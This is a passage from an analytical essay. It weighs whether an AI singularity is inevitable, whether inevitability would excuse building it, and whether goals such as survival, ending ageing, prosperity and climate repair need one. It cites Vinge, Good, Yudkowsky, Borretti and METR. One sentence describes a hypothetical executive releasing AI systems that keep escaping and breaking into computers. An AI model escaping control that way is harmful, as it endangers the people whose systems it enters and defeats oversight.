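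Governments have done less than the companies asked for. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. A few days earlier, the United States and China had announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but neither country agreed to slow down. Washington and Moscow agreed in June 1963 to set up a teleprinter link, which did not limit any weapons either, but both signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August.

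These cases count against the claim that competitors can never hold back, but they are poor evidence that competitors could do so for long. Every pause so far has lasted weeks or months, and the companies chose how long to wait.

### Delay and permanent prevention

Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology, but deny that they can give up a decisive one for good. Lovely replies that it matters a great deal whether AGI arrives in five years or a hundred. As an example of a long delay, he cites GPT-2, one of OpenAI's early language models. Enough computing power to train it existed more than a decade before OpenAI did so, but people did not know whether it was worth doing. That delay is much longer than the two years that Barnett and colleagues give for GPT-4.

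A ban on superintelligence would have to be very reliable to delay a singularity by even a century. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting a hundred years, it could have only about a 0.1 percent chance of failing in any one year. Since 1968, the chance of a new nuclear state appearing in any one year has been about 7 percent. A ban that failed at that rate would have an even chance of lasting ten years.

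These rates could change over time. If AI research largely stopped, engineers would have fewer opportunities to learn, as happened with nuclear power, and the people who know how to build frontier models would eventually retire. Accidents and abuses can also strengthen a ban for a long time. AI Impacts notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima disaster, and opponents of challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left men with syphilis untreated. The break-in at Hugging Face might play a similar role for AI. But a ban that works prevents the disasters that would remind people why they wanted it, and cheaper computers make the ban easier to break.

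Many supporters of restraint do not want it to be permanent. Biologists suspended some experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974, agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, the next year, and then resumed work. The Statement on Superintelligence likewise includes conditions for lifting its ban. If those conditions were met and someone then built a superintelligence, the ban would have worked as its supporters intended, and a singularity could still occur.

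## Whether inevitability would justify building it

Barnett and colleagues predict that machines will take over every job, and they say people's only real choice is "whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to start it. Their company, Mechanize, is trying to hasten it by making simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data for AI, according to the launch announcement reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*.

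Even if a singularity will happen whatever people choose, that alone does not justify any of the four conclusions described here. Some people conclude that hastening it does no harm, and others that decent people should build it before someone worse does. A few think that whatever evolution or history is bound to produce must be good. Many people who work on AI safety conclude that trying to prevent it is a waste of effort, so they should only try to steer it.

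### Hastening what will happen anyway

The choice that Barnett and colleagues describe leaves out the option of delay. They accept that bans and regulations can delay a technology, so someone who believes everything else in their essay could still try to delay this one. Even if the technology is inevitable, that doesn't show whether building it sooner is better than building it later.

In *On Inevitability*, Borretti compares the step from "eventually" to "today" with a man's reasoning that he will die someday, so he might as well die now. A murderer can't excuse himself by pointing out that his victim was mortal, because he took away the years the victim had left. Similarly, if a catastrophe is certain to happen by 2060 and somebody's work brings it forward to 2050, that person has taken ten years from everyone alive in 2050. Bringing a good event forward by ten years would be a great benefit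 for the same reason.

Barnett and colleagues seem to see this, because they argue separately that full automation is desirable. They expect medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. People should hasten automation if it would be good and delay it if it would be bad, whether or not they can avoid it, so the recommendation depends almost entirely on whether Barnett and colleagues are right that it is desirable. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with them, thinks that founding Mechanize made sense given their other beliefs, including that AGI is fairly far off and that speeding up AI would not make its problems harder to solve.

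If a singularity is inevitable and would turn out the same whenever it came, less is at stake in hastening it, because only the years in between would change. But the timing might affect the outcome. Earlier in 2025, Barnett guessed that human wages had a 1 in 3 chance of crashing below subsistence level within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Mechanize answers that redistribution would still let most people live far better than they do now. How well redistribution worked would depend on taxes and laws, and a legislature with twenty years to write them would probably do better than one with five.

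Drago calls the outlook of Barnett and colleagues "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved or damned. He means the belief that technology follows a course beyond human control, so nobody is to blame for speeding it up. He notes that Calvin nevertheless preached incessantly, and that Marx wrote a pamphlet to encourage a revolution he considered certain. In Drago's view, people who truly believed their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to work for it. This is unfair, because someone can be certain of an event and still want it sooner. Marx wrote that a society could "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". But anyone who gives this reply admits that their work changes the date, which makes them responsible for the change.

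### Whether it matters that someone else would do it

An engineer might answer that her work doesn't change the date, because the company would hire somebody else. Philosophers and career advisers call this "replaceability". In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. If the next applicant would have saved nine, Sophie's work saves only one extra life a week.

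MacAskill applies the same subtraction to harm. Suppose Sophie joins a petrochemical company so that she can give away most of her salary. Somebody else would have done the job and caused about as much pollution, so nobody is worse off, and the people who receive her donations are better off. MacAskill doesn't extend this defence to hit men or concentration camp guards. He also considers jobs in which Sophie would change who gets hurt, such as speculating on wheat. For these, he requires that the harm be an unintended side effect, and that she either do less harm than her replacement would or do much more good with her donations. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog objects that the harm can be too large for donations to offset. It estimates that the people who packaged mortgages into securities would have to give away more than they ever earned.

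MacAskill's example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. Few AI researchers can defend their work in a similar way. A leading laboratory presumably hires the applicant it expects to make the most progress, so if it chooses well, a singularity would arrive sooner than if it had hired someone else.

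80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that MacAskill co-founded, later retreated from the strong form of the argument. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) points out that replaceability shows only that a person's impact is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller. If a job does great harm, a person who is responsible for only half of it still does a lot of harm. An employer may fail to find anyone else at the same salary, or the second-best candidate may be much worse. If the second-best candidate is good, she is now free to work elsewhere, which in AI might mean a rival laboratory. 80,000 Hours apologised for sometimes presenting a misleadingly simple version of the argument, including as a partial defence of harmful jobs.

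The philosopher Jonathan Glover gave an example in 1975 that answers another possible argument, that one engineer among thousands contributes too little to matter. As Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2019) explain it, a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but together the bandits take every villager's lunch of a hundred beans. Glover argued that each bandit has done as much harm as if he had stolen one whole lunch. The same arithmetic applies to an engineer whose work brings a fatal catastrophe forward by one hour. Eight billion people would each lose an hour, or about 900,000 years of life in total.

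Even if someone else would certainly have built the machine, that might not excuse building it. 80,000 Hours notes that, on most moral theories that don't judge acts only by their results, it is wrong to shoot somebody whom a hitman is about to shoot anyway. Theories that do judge acts only by their results seem unable to condemn an act that makes no difference, as Kagan explains in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). Suppose two companies each release a machine that would have killed everyone by itself. Neither company made things worse, given what the other did, yet it would be absurd to conclude that nobody did any harm. Derek Parfit suggested that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. *Plural harm* (2023) argues that the best-known attempts to develop this idea fail, so philosophers still disagree about how to explain what the companies did wrong.

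### One year earlier, one point riskier

Suppose superintelligence would arrive in 2040 with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone if a new developer stayed out of the field, and in 2039 with an 11 percent chance if it entered. With eight billion people alive, the extra percentage point amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Roughly 60 million people die each year from all causes, so the added risk would outweigh the year gained even if a good superintelligence immediately ended all death.

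Now suppose there is a 90 percent chance that, if this developer stays out, another will enter and have exactly the same effects. The expected toll of entering falls, but only to 8 million deaths. For it to fall below one death, the chance that nobody takes the developer's place would have to be less than one in 80 million.

If the developer were unusually careful and lowered the chance of disaster to 9 percent, entering would look very good instead. So before "it would happen anyway" can excuse anything, someone has to know:

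- when superintelligence would arrive if the developer stayed out;
- how dangerous it would be then, which depends on what researchers and governments would do with the extra year;
- whether another developer would fill the gap, how quickly, and with how much care;
- whether rivals would respond to the new competitor by working faster or testing less;
- how much good a year's earlier arrival would do, and for whom;
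- whether the developer has any right to impose the risk, even if the expected benefits are larger.

The example already assumes that superintelligence arrives either way, so being certain of its arrival does not help with any of these.

### Better us than them

In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

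Politicians often defend arms sales in the same way. In *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, Christensen calls this the "inconsequence argument", meaning that a sale makes no morally relevant difference if the regime would otherwise get its weapons elsewhere. He cites Philip Hammond, a former British foreign secretary, as someone who used it. Altman went further, since he thought a different builder would make things better.

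If a disaster is twice as likely when a reckless company builds superintelligence, that could be a very good reason for a careful company to build it instead. But replaceability arguments are about filling a vacancy. If one person takes a job at a petrochemical company, another applicant doesn't get it. When a new AI company opens, the existing ones carry on, so the world gets the careful builder as well as the reckless one. Google kept developing AI after OpenAI was founded. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and all three companies now compete.

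Suppose a reckless company working alone would have a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a careful one 10 percent. If they race, both skip some tests, and the figures rise to 25 and 15 percent. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 20 percent, so the careful company hasn't reduced the risk by entering. It could reduce the risk by hiring away researchers the reckless company needed, or by getting far enough ahead to restore the tests. It would increase the risk if its products attracted more investors and competitors. Whether it helps therefore depends on how the rest of the industry reacts, not just on its founders' good intentions.

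The argument also depends on the rival's behaviour being fixed. The Conversation's *Can selling weapons to oppressive and violent states ever be justified* criticises this assumption in the case of British sales of tear gas to Hong Kong. If the British government thought Hong Kong should not have easy access to tear gas, it could have tried to persuade its American allies not to supply it, instead of using their behaviour as an excuse. A company that says it is building superintelligence only because others would should be trying seriously to get everybody to stop, and should be willing to stop if they do.

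Borretti describes an executive who thinks superintelligence is inevitable and imminent. He must release whatever he has, even if his systems keep escaping and breaking into other people's computers, because otherwise someone else will get there first. He entered the race because he thought he would be more careful than his rivals, but competing with them now gives him a reason to be less careful.

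### What history produces

Kurzweil describes the spread of order through the universe as the purpose of technological change, and he has called the singularity "our destiny", according to Fisher and Severini. The founders of effective accelerationism see resistance to intelligence as resistance to nature. Such language makes an outcome sound good as well as certain. But winning a competition shows only that the winner is good at competing. Evolution, for example, produced the smallpox virus as well as human kindness. Borretti calls it a superstition to think that humanity must die off to fulfil a historical purpose, and compares the idea to drinking poison because history has foreordained it.

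Vinge thought that evolution had left people with a habit of seeing competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one "based on fang and talon".

A more reasonable version of this argument is that most major technologies of the past two centuries have made people's lives better, so perhaps the next one will too. That is real evidence, but past technologies spread largely because people wanted to buy and use them, which tended to favour technologies that were good for people. If Borretti is right that a superintelligent economy would leave people out, their preferences would no longer have this effect. Some philosophers and technologists would welcome machine successors even then, but they need to argue that those successors would be valuable, not just that they are coming.

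### Steering what cannot be stopped

The conclusion that only steering a singularity is worthwhile is more plausible, because people can sometimes influence the effects of an event they can't prevent. Vinge thought that people could not prevent a singularity, but he also wrote that "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions".

But if competition defeats every ban, as Vinge believed, it could also defeat every safety measure that slows a developer down. Vinge himself argued that any built-in rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so people would favour the more dangerous machine. And if rivals can agree on safety rules that slow them down, they may also be able to agree to wait.

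A company might survive a safety test that takes two weeks but not a ban on its main product, so there is still some room for precaution. Some safety work also helps whoever does it. Drago points out that people can choose to develop defences against cyberattacks before better ways of attacking, an approach called differential technological development. He thinks the order matters especially for AI that assists workers, because the market for it is strongest while ordinary people still have wages to spend. If machines replaced too many workers first, that market might never recover.

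Knowing which approach to favor is also difficult. Vinge suggested putting more effort into amplifying human intelligence, and had hoped this would prove clearly safer than building AI. In the end he was sure only that it might give people more options, and he worried that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite".

Even if steering works, prevention may still be worthwhile unless a singularity is completely certain. Suppose a singularity has a 90 percent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 20 percent chance of being a disaster, so the total risk is 18 percent. A campaign that cuts the chance of a singularity to 88 percent lowers the total risk by 0.4 points. Research that cuts the chance of disaster by one point lowers the total risk by 0.9 points, so steering is the better use of effort. But if a singularity would have an 80 percent chance of being a disaster, the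 same campaign lowers the total risk by 1.6 points, while the research still lowers it by only 0.9.

Borretti believes the danger is at least that high, and that belief in inevitability stops safety researchers from noticing what the danger implies. He imagines a government that pays everyone a basic income after machines have taken all the jobs. Eventually, he argues, its leaders will ask why they should support people who can neither strike nor rebel. Those who think superintelligence is inevitable reply that society will need good laws and institutions. Borretti thinks no law can protect people who have become economically useless, so the only solution is not to build superintelligence. He is probably too confident. Wealthy countries already support many people who will never work again, though voters who do work, or hope to retire, have an interest in keeping that system. But he is right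 that someone who has ruled out prevention will keep looking for a safe way to build superintelligence even if there isn't one. Someone who has ruled out prevention can also easily overlook delay, which may be the most useful kind of steering if safety research needs time.

### Forecasts that help to come true

Fisher and Severini worry that belief in AGI will help to bring it about, which can happen in at least three ways. Investors fund what they expect to succeed, talented people join projects that seem important, and competitors who expect somebody to build AGI race to be first. The Manhattan Project shows that people can race even when the belief behind it is false, since fear of a German bomb helped to produce an American one.

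The evidence for AI is suggestive. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) wrote that he and people at other leading laboratories expected AI to get much better, and that "we're putting our money down on this prediction". He estimated that year's spending on AI training infrastructure at tens of billions of dollars and expected hundreds of billions the next year. Mechanize invites readers of its job advertisement to "help accelerate the inevitable". Drago thinks the company makes its forecast to recruit people, though he offers no direct evidence of the founders' motives.

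Forecasts may also draw on other forecasts. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* relied on surveys of experts, but Fisher and Severini note that about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run. Readers could easily have mistaken the results for the independent judgement of a whole profession.

None of this separates the effect of believing in inevitability from the effect of believing that AI will be profitable. Clark says he came to his view reluctantly, after a decade in which more computation kept producing new abilities. Those results would have attracted money even if nobody had used the word "inevitable". His forecast also depends on people continuing to give the technology the resources it needs. An investor who thought AGI would arrive on the same day whatever he did would have no reason to pay to speed it up, though he might pay to own a share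 of it. To measure the effect of the belief itself, someone would need to compare the actions of developers who had similar evidence and incentives but disagreed about inevitability, which nobody seems to have done.

A defender of the forecast can reply that it may be correct even if it helps to cause the event. Depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and their expectation is then correct. However, more than one forecast can be correct in this way. Suppose that if investors put the chance of a singularity by 2045 at 90 percent, they will fund enough research to make it 90 percent, and if they put it at 20 percent, they will fund only enough to make it 20 percent. Either forecast would be accurate if investors believed it, and neither would support the claim that a singularity will happen whatever people choose.

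Forecasts can also help prevent what they predict. If enough voters and officials believe that companies are about to build something uncontrollable, they may ban it. They are less likely to try if the same forecasters have convinced them that a ban would be useless.

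## The case that humanity needs a singularity, and the other routes

Some people want a singularity, whether or not it is inevitable, because they think humanity cannot get something it badly needs without one. This claim has to be tested separately for each goal, by asking whether a singularity would achieve the goal and whether anything less would. If something less would, a singularity is not necessary for that goal, however well it would work.

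A few writers have claimed that enough intelligence would achieve every goal at once. In *Sites*, a mailing-list message he wrote at seventeen, Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay whose "Interim Meaning Of Life" was to reach the singularity as fast as possible. The essay holds that problems are only "hard to a certain level of intelligence" and would all be obvious to a much higher one. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) quote and reject a similar slogan from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind: "Solve intelligence, then use that to solve everything else."

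### Surviving other dangers

Good opened his 1965 paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He drafted it in 1963 and 1964, soon after the Cuban missile crisis. After that opening, he went straight on to how people might design the machine and did not argue that nothing else could save humanity. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had expected people to hand all the problems of science and technology to machines, which would lead either to Utopia or to human extermination. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace", based on computerised cooperation between countries, so he may have hoped that machines would help governments avoid war.

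Humanity has survived for more than sixty years without an ultraintelligent machine. That is only weak evidence against Good's claim, because people may have been lucky. If the chance of a war that ended civilisation had been 1 percent every year since 1964, there would still have been a 54 percent chance of getting this far. But a high risk of war does not show that only a machine can reduce it, since treaties and better warning systems can reduce it too.

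Good later changed his mind. James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013) quotes an autobiographical note from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by the machines.

Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, gives a fuller argument for the survival claim. He expected somebody to develop nanotechnology soon, and expected a war fought with it to follow. Nuclear weapons have features that make nuclear war unlikely, he thought, but nanotechnological weapons do not. People therefore needed at least one mind of greater-than-human intelligence, with enough power to prevent the catastrophe, before the weapons arrived. To see which kind of mind could come in time, he estimated when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress, assuming that none of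 the others came first:

| Technology | Yudkowsky's estimate |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010, or earlier |
| Adults re-engineered to be more rational | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands that link a brain to a computer | 2020 |
| Useful work by people whose brains were altered in childhood | 2030 |
| Uploading, which copies a human mind into a computer | 2040 |

By these estimates AI would come ten years too late, but he thought money and effort could speed it up more easily than they could speed up uploading. He therefore proposed to finish by 2010, preferably by 2005.

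Nobody has built the kind of nanotechnology Yudkowsky feared, so the argument was wrong about timing. A modern version could replace nanotechnology with engineered viruses, but its proponents would still have to show that only a superhuman mind could protect people from them. Yudkowsky's plan also included a fallback in case nanotechnology came before a singularity, in which some people might survive in self-sufficient space stations. He thought the survivors would eventually create a singularity, but they would have lived without one until then.

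He has since reversed his position too. *When it comes to AI think protopia not dystopia or utopia* quotes his 2023 article in Time, which says that the most likely result of building superhuman AI in anything like current circumstances is that everyone on Earth will die. Both reversals are about what a superintelligence would do to people, so they don't show that the other dangers are small.

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) seriously considered how people might survive without a singularity, though he still thought one was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. He imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which people never work out how to write the software a singularity would need, and nerds in old people's homes in 2040 are still asking where it is. Huge software projects collapse, demand for better chips dries up because nobody can use them,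 and Moore's law fails.

Vinge described three possible futures without a singularity. In "A Return to MADness", countries go back to threatening each other with huge nuclear arsenals, and this ends in nuclear war on a "bad afternoon". The Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), a summary by the talk's hosts, adds that humanity then dwindles to extinction, and traces the disaster to environmental stress "that a Singularity might have cured". In "The Golden Age", the population settles peacefully at around 3 billion and people live well for thousands of years. In "The Wheel of Time", which Vinge found much more plausible than the Golden Age, civilisation repeatedly falls or staggers and then recovers. The last two futures include a very long human future without superintelligence, although he warned that the worst disaster in such a cycle could kill everyone.

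Vinge considered self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth the best hope for long-term survival. Suppose a settlement has a 1 percent chance of destroying itself each year. One settlement alone has a 63 percent chance of doing so within a century. If there are ten and their disasters are independent, the chance that all of them are gone is only about 1 percent. They would also learn from each other's mistakes, which a species with one planet cannot do. (The disasters would not be independent if one war or one hostile superintelligence could reach every settlement.)

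This route is slow too. Putting a kilogram into orbit cost $5,000 to $10,000 when Vinge spoke, and he wanted the price to fall by at least a factor of ten before anyone tried to send large numbers of people. By the early 2020s, the lowest list prices had fallen to about $1,500 to $3,000 per kilogram.

Long-term survival requires the yearly risk of extinction to fall, because even a small constant risk makes extinction almost certain eventually. A friendly superintelligence might reduce that risk more than anything else could. That would make a singularity very useful for survival, but Good made the much stronger claim that survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

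### Ending ageing and disease

Kurzweil predicted in his 2005 book that the singularity would let people reverse ageing and illness. Kelly's objection to "thinkism", that thought cannot replace slow experiments, applies to this prediction. In his essay on The Technium, he adds that physicists a thousand times more intelligent than today's would still need a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than the real process only because they leave something out, and somebody still has to check at the speed of the real process whether the omissions matter.

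Kelly is right that intelligence can't shorten an experiment that has to take five years, but it can reduce the number of experiments needed. If researchers needed ten rounds of five-year trials, one after another, to find a treatment, the search would take fifty years. A superintelligence that chose its trials well enough to need only two rounds would take ten years. It could also run many trials at once. So Kelly's argument shows that a cure couldn't be instant, but it could still come far sooner.

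Amodei reaches a similar figure in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of an AI more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields, and expects them to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He doubts that they would transform the world in days, because they would have to wait for experiments, work with poor data and obey laws on human trials, and because some systems are too complex to predict.

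Amodei's forecast doesn't require an intelligence explosion, because it includes no runaway series of redesigns. But its machines are more intelligent than people, and if they changed the world faster than people could control, they would fit Vinge's version of a singularity. If Amodei is right, someone who says that medicine needs a singularity might be correct about Vinge's version but wrong about Good's.

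People have made great progress against most diseases without a singularity. Average life expectancy worldwide has more than doubled since 1900, and vaccination eradicated smallpox. Specialised AI is already speeding up some of the work. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which can only predict protein structures, has predicted more than 200 million of them, though drugs that chemists design with its help still have to go through trials.

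Ageing has been much harder. Jeanne Calment, who died in France in 1997 at 122, is still the oldest person on record. Medicine has greatly increased the number of people who reach old age but has not clearly raised the maximum lifespan. The necessity claim is most plausible for this goal, but nobody has shown that ordinary research could not achieve it in a few centuries.

### What AI has accelerated so far

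If present AI were already speeding up every science, the case for waiting for something greater would be weak. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks for changes in the rate of discovery around January 2026, whether or not anyone attributed them to AI. The clearest change is in the discovery of software security flaws. The developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by 5 August. AI found at least 18 of the 39. Across software, the number of disclosed flaws was 45 percent higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have used rose by only 10 percent.

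METR thinks progress in mathematics is probably accelerating, though the acceleration is hard to measure. In 2026, people working with AI solved three problems from well-known lists. One result was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Stephen Smale had included the conjecture among his problems for the century. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July, though more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries.

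METR found no clear acceleration in seven measures of algorithmic progress. The chess program Stockfish has gained a steady 50 or so Elo points a year since 2013. Another measure is the best proven bound on ω, the exponent that describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large matrices grows with their size. Mathematicians lowered it by only 0.0024 in six steps after 2010. In *Import AI 470*, Clark reports that researchers have since lowered it by about 0.0001, and then by a further 0.00006 or so after AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, rewrote their optimisation program. He calls the overall pattern "pockets of lumpy acceleration".

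METR suggests several explanations, including how much people spend on each problem and whether companies keep their discoveries secret. Another is that a computer can often check a mathematical proof or an attack on a program quickly and cheaply. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also finds faster improvement in programming and mathematics, but warns that this may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify. A drug against ageing would be extremely hard to verify.

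METR's figures cannot show whether AI is speeding up medicine, because most work in biology has no single score. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) looked more broadly at research papers and found that they did not contain more theorems, figures or tables than before. Output per author had risen, but mostly because papers had more co-authors. Brand suggests that the biggest effect of language models on academic science so far might be more research about language models. His paper came before some of this year's best results.

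### Abundance and the climate

In 2024, Altman predicted "massive prosperity" from AI and said triumphs such as fixing the climate would eventually become commonplace. Ordinary growth also produces prosperity. If income per person grows by 2 percent a year, it becomes seven times larger in a century. Whether that is enough depends on what someone means by prosperity. Making everyone fifty times richer would take almost two hundred years at that rate, so a person who wants this soon has a reason to want a singularity.

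Ending extreme poverty requires much less than a singularity. Roughly 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. Giving each of them a full $3 a day would cost about $880 billion a year, which is less than 1 percent of what the world produces. The money exists, so the difficulty is getting people to pay it and delivering it through governments that are often weak or corrupt. A singularity might make the money easier to give up, but people would still have to choose to give it.

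Siddarth and colleagues doubt that companies trying to replace workers will share the gains. They propose technology that helps people work and cooperate instead. They cite the four decades after the Second World War, when new technology created work about as fast as it removed it. Workers' share of income held steady, and American productivity grew about twice as fast as before. This shows that rapid growth can benefit workers without machines that match human intelligence, but strong trade unions and government policy also helped workers then, so better tools alone might not bring the same conditions back.

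The strongest claim about the climate is that people should accept more emissions now to build a superintelligence that will repair the damage. In 2024, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued for building more data centres because "we are never going to meet our climate goals anyway". *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a book on AI ethics, replies that climate change is largely a coordination problem, because countries and companies would have to act against their short-term interests. A clever plan might not persuade them, and there may be no plan that is effective, affordable and morally acceptable to everybody.

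A superintelligence could get around this in two ways. It might make clean energy so cheap that everyone would adopt it out of self-interest, without needing an agreement. The chapter acknowledges this possibility. Or it might have the power to force governments to act, which would limit warming but leave people with a ruler they could not remove. If it could only give advice, governments could ignore it, as they often ignore climate scientists.

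A singularity might also come too late to prevent some of the harm from climate change. People emit about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and each trillion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C. If emissions stayed at that level until 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, they would add about a third of a degree of warming. A superintelligence might later remove the gas from the air, but it could not bring back extinct species or people who had died in heatwaves.

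AI produces only a small part of the world's emissions, so the chapter goes too far when it warns that trying to build superintelligence could cause human extinction through climate change. But people do not need a superintelligence to repair the climate. They already have solar panels, wind turbines, nuclear plants and batteries, and mostly need to build more of them. Steel, cement and aviation are harder to clean up. Better engineering would help with those, and specialised AI could contribute to it.

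### More intelligent people, and better ones

Vinge hoped that people might amplify their own intelligence, which is one of his four routes to a singularity. If amplification made people superhuman, it would therefore count as a singularity, at least if the change were fast enough, and the claim that people need a singularity to become superhumanly intelligent would be true by definition. A smaller goal, such as raising average intelligence by ten points, would not require a singularity. Schooling, removing lead from petrol and adding iodine to salt have probably all raised test scores.

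Changing the brain directly may be harder. In the 1996 message, Yudkowsky also announced "Algernon's Law", the claim that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage. If a small change to the brain had only benefits, it would probably have evolved already. But a change that hinders reproduction can still benefit a person. A brain that used a fifth more energy would have been dangerous in a famine, but today its owner would only need to eat a little more. The law therefore gives engineers a reason to expect drawbacks, though some may now be tolerable.

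A singularity is less clearly sufficient for improving people's moral capacity than for any other goal, because intelligent people can use their intelligence to find excuses. Yudkowsky suggested that watching scans of their own brains might teach people to notice when they were rationalising, and he hoped that some would become hard to corrupt. He had no experiments to support this. A superintelligence could perhaps teach people to be kinder, but only if it had that goal and people were willing to learn.

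People can also make better decisions together without becoming better individually. Siddarth and colleagues cite Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy, including a 2015 consultation about Uber. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own, but couldn't reply to each other. Software grouped people who voted alike and showed which statements had support in several groups. The government used some of the results when it wrote its rules. This was a modest success, since a dispute about taxis is much easier to settle than a war, but it took only ordinary software and a few months.

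### Needed by a date

Defenders of the necessity claim have a good reply to most of this, which is that the other routes may work, but too slowly for people alive now. If ordinary medicine ended ageing in 2200, that would be too late for everyone reading about it today. Humanity may therefore not need a singularity to end ageing, even if people now alive need one to escape it.

The deadline depends on the person. Kurzweil was born in 1948, so he would be 97 at his own date for the singularity. He hopes to get there by way of partial treatments, each of which keeps people alive until the next. How fast would these have to improve? Suppose someone can expect to live another 15 years, and medicine adds g years to that expectation during each year that passes. If g is below 1, the remaining time runs out after:

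15/(1 − g) years

In rich countries, the life expectancy of people aged 65 has risen by very roughly one year per decade since 1950, so g is about 0.1 and the person lives for 17 years. If g were 0.5, it would be 30 years. If g reached 1, the expected end would stay 15 years away for as long as medicine kept up the pace. Medicine would have to improve about ten times as fast as it has, which is close to the speed-up that Amodei predicts without an intelligence explosion. (The gains may not scale like this, because past improvements came largely from treating heart disease and from people giving up smoking, and nobody can repeat them.)

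The version of the argument with a deadline requires much faster medical progress. AI systems that never redesign themselves might provide that, so even this version does not clearly require Good's intelligence explosion. Someone who is already 90 would probably die before anything, including a singularity in 2045, could help.

The speed of the other routes also depends on how much people invest in them. America's National Institute on Aging had a budget of about $4.5 billion in 2024, and much of that went to research on Alzheimer's disease. Technology companies spend many times as much on AI data centres. If ageing research is slow partly because it gets little funding, its slowness is weak evidence that only a singularity could succeed.

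Deadlines give people a reason to hurry, but hurrying may make the result more dangerous, so people have to weigh the years saved against the added risk. A deadline also doesn't show that a singularity can arrive in time, just as a dying patient's need for a drug by Friday doesn't mean anyone knows how to make it.

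## Why a lack of alternatives does not show feasibility

Someone who believes that only a singularity would end ageing might conclude that a singularity must be achievable, because otherwise everybody will go on dying. Few people state this argument outright, but it is easy to slip into when the goal matters a great deal. Written out, it looks like this:

1. People must reach G.
2. Only a singularity would reach G.
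3. So people can bring about a singularity.

"Must" could mean that people are certain to reach G, or only that they badly need to. If they are certain to reach it, the conclusion follows, but the fact that ageing is bad doesn't show that they are. If they only need to reach it, the conclusion doesn't follow, because people often need things they cannot have.

Adding the premise that G can be reached makes the argument valid. Without that premise, the necessity claim is equally consistent with G being unreachable. Two people could agree that only a singularity would end ageing, yet one could infer that a singularity is feasible and the other that ageing will never end.

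Suppose a patient has a fatal illness and her doctors have one untested drug left. The drug would still be her only option if the bottle contained chalk. Doctors have faced a similar choice with rabies, which kills almost everyone who develops symptoms. In 2004, doctors in Milwaukee put an infected teenager into a coma, and she survived. Other doctors had nothing better to offer, so they tried the same treatment on dozens of patients, and nearly all of them died.

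Yudkowsky came close to treating a lack of alternatives as evidence of feasibility in his 1999 plan to build AI before a war fought with nanotechnology. He had a reason to prefer AI to uploading, but even the best of several routes can be infeasible.

### What elimination can show

The best defence of the argument is that ruling out alternatives can raise a probability. Suppose at most one of three routes to G works. Each has a 20 percent chance of being the one, which leaves a 40 percent chance that none works. If researchers then rule out two of them, the third has a chance of:

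0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3

More generally, if the last route's initial probability was p and the initial probability that no route works was n, ruling out the other routes raises the last route's probability to p/(p + n). This equals 1 only if n was zero.

| Routes ruled out | Chance that the last route works | Chance that none works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40% |
| One | 25% | 50% |
| Two | 33% | 67% |

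After two routes fail, the third is therefore more likely to succeed than it was before, but the chance of achieving G has fallen from 60 percent to 33 percent.

Detectives can rely on elimination because somebody committed the crime. If only three people were in a locked house and two of them have alibis, the third is guilty. Eliminating all but one proposed way to end ageing does not show that the last one would work, because nothing guarantees that ageing can be ended.

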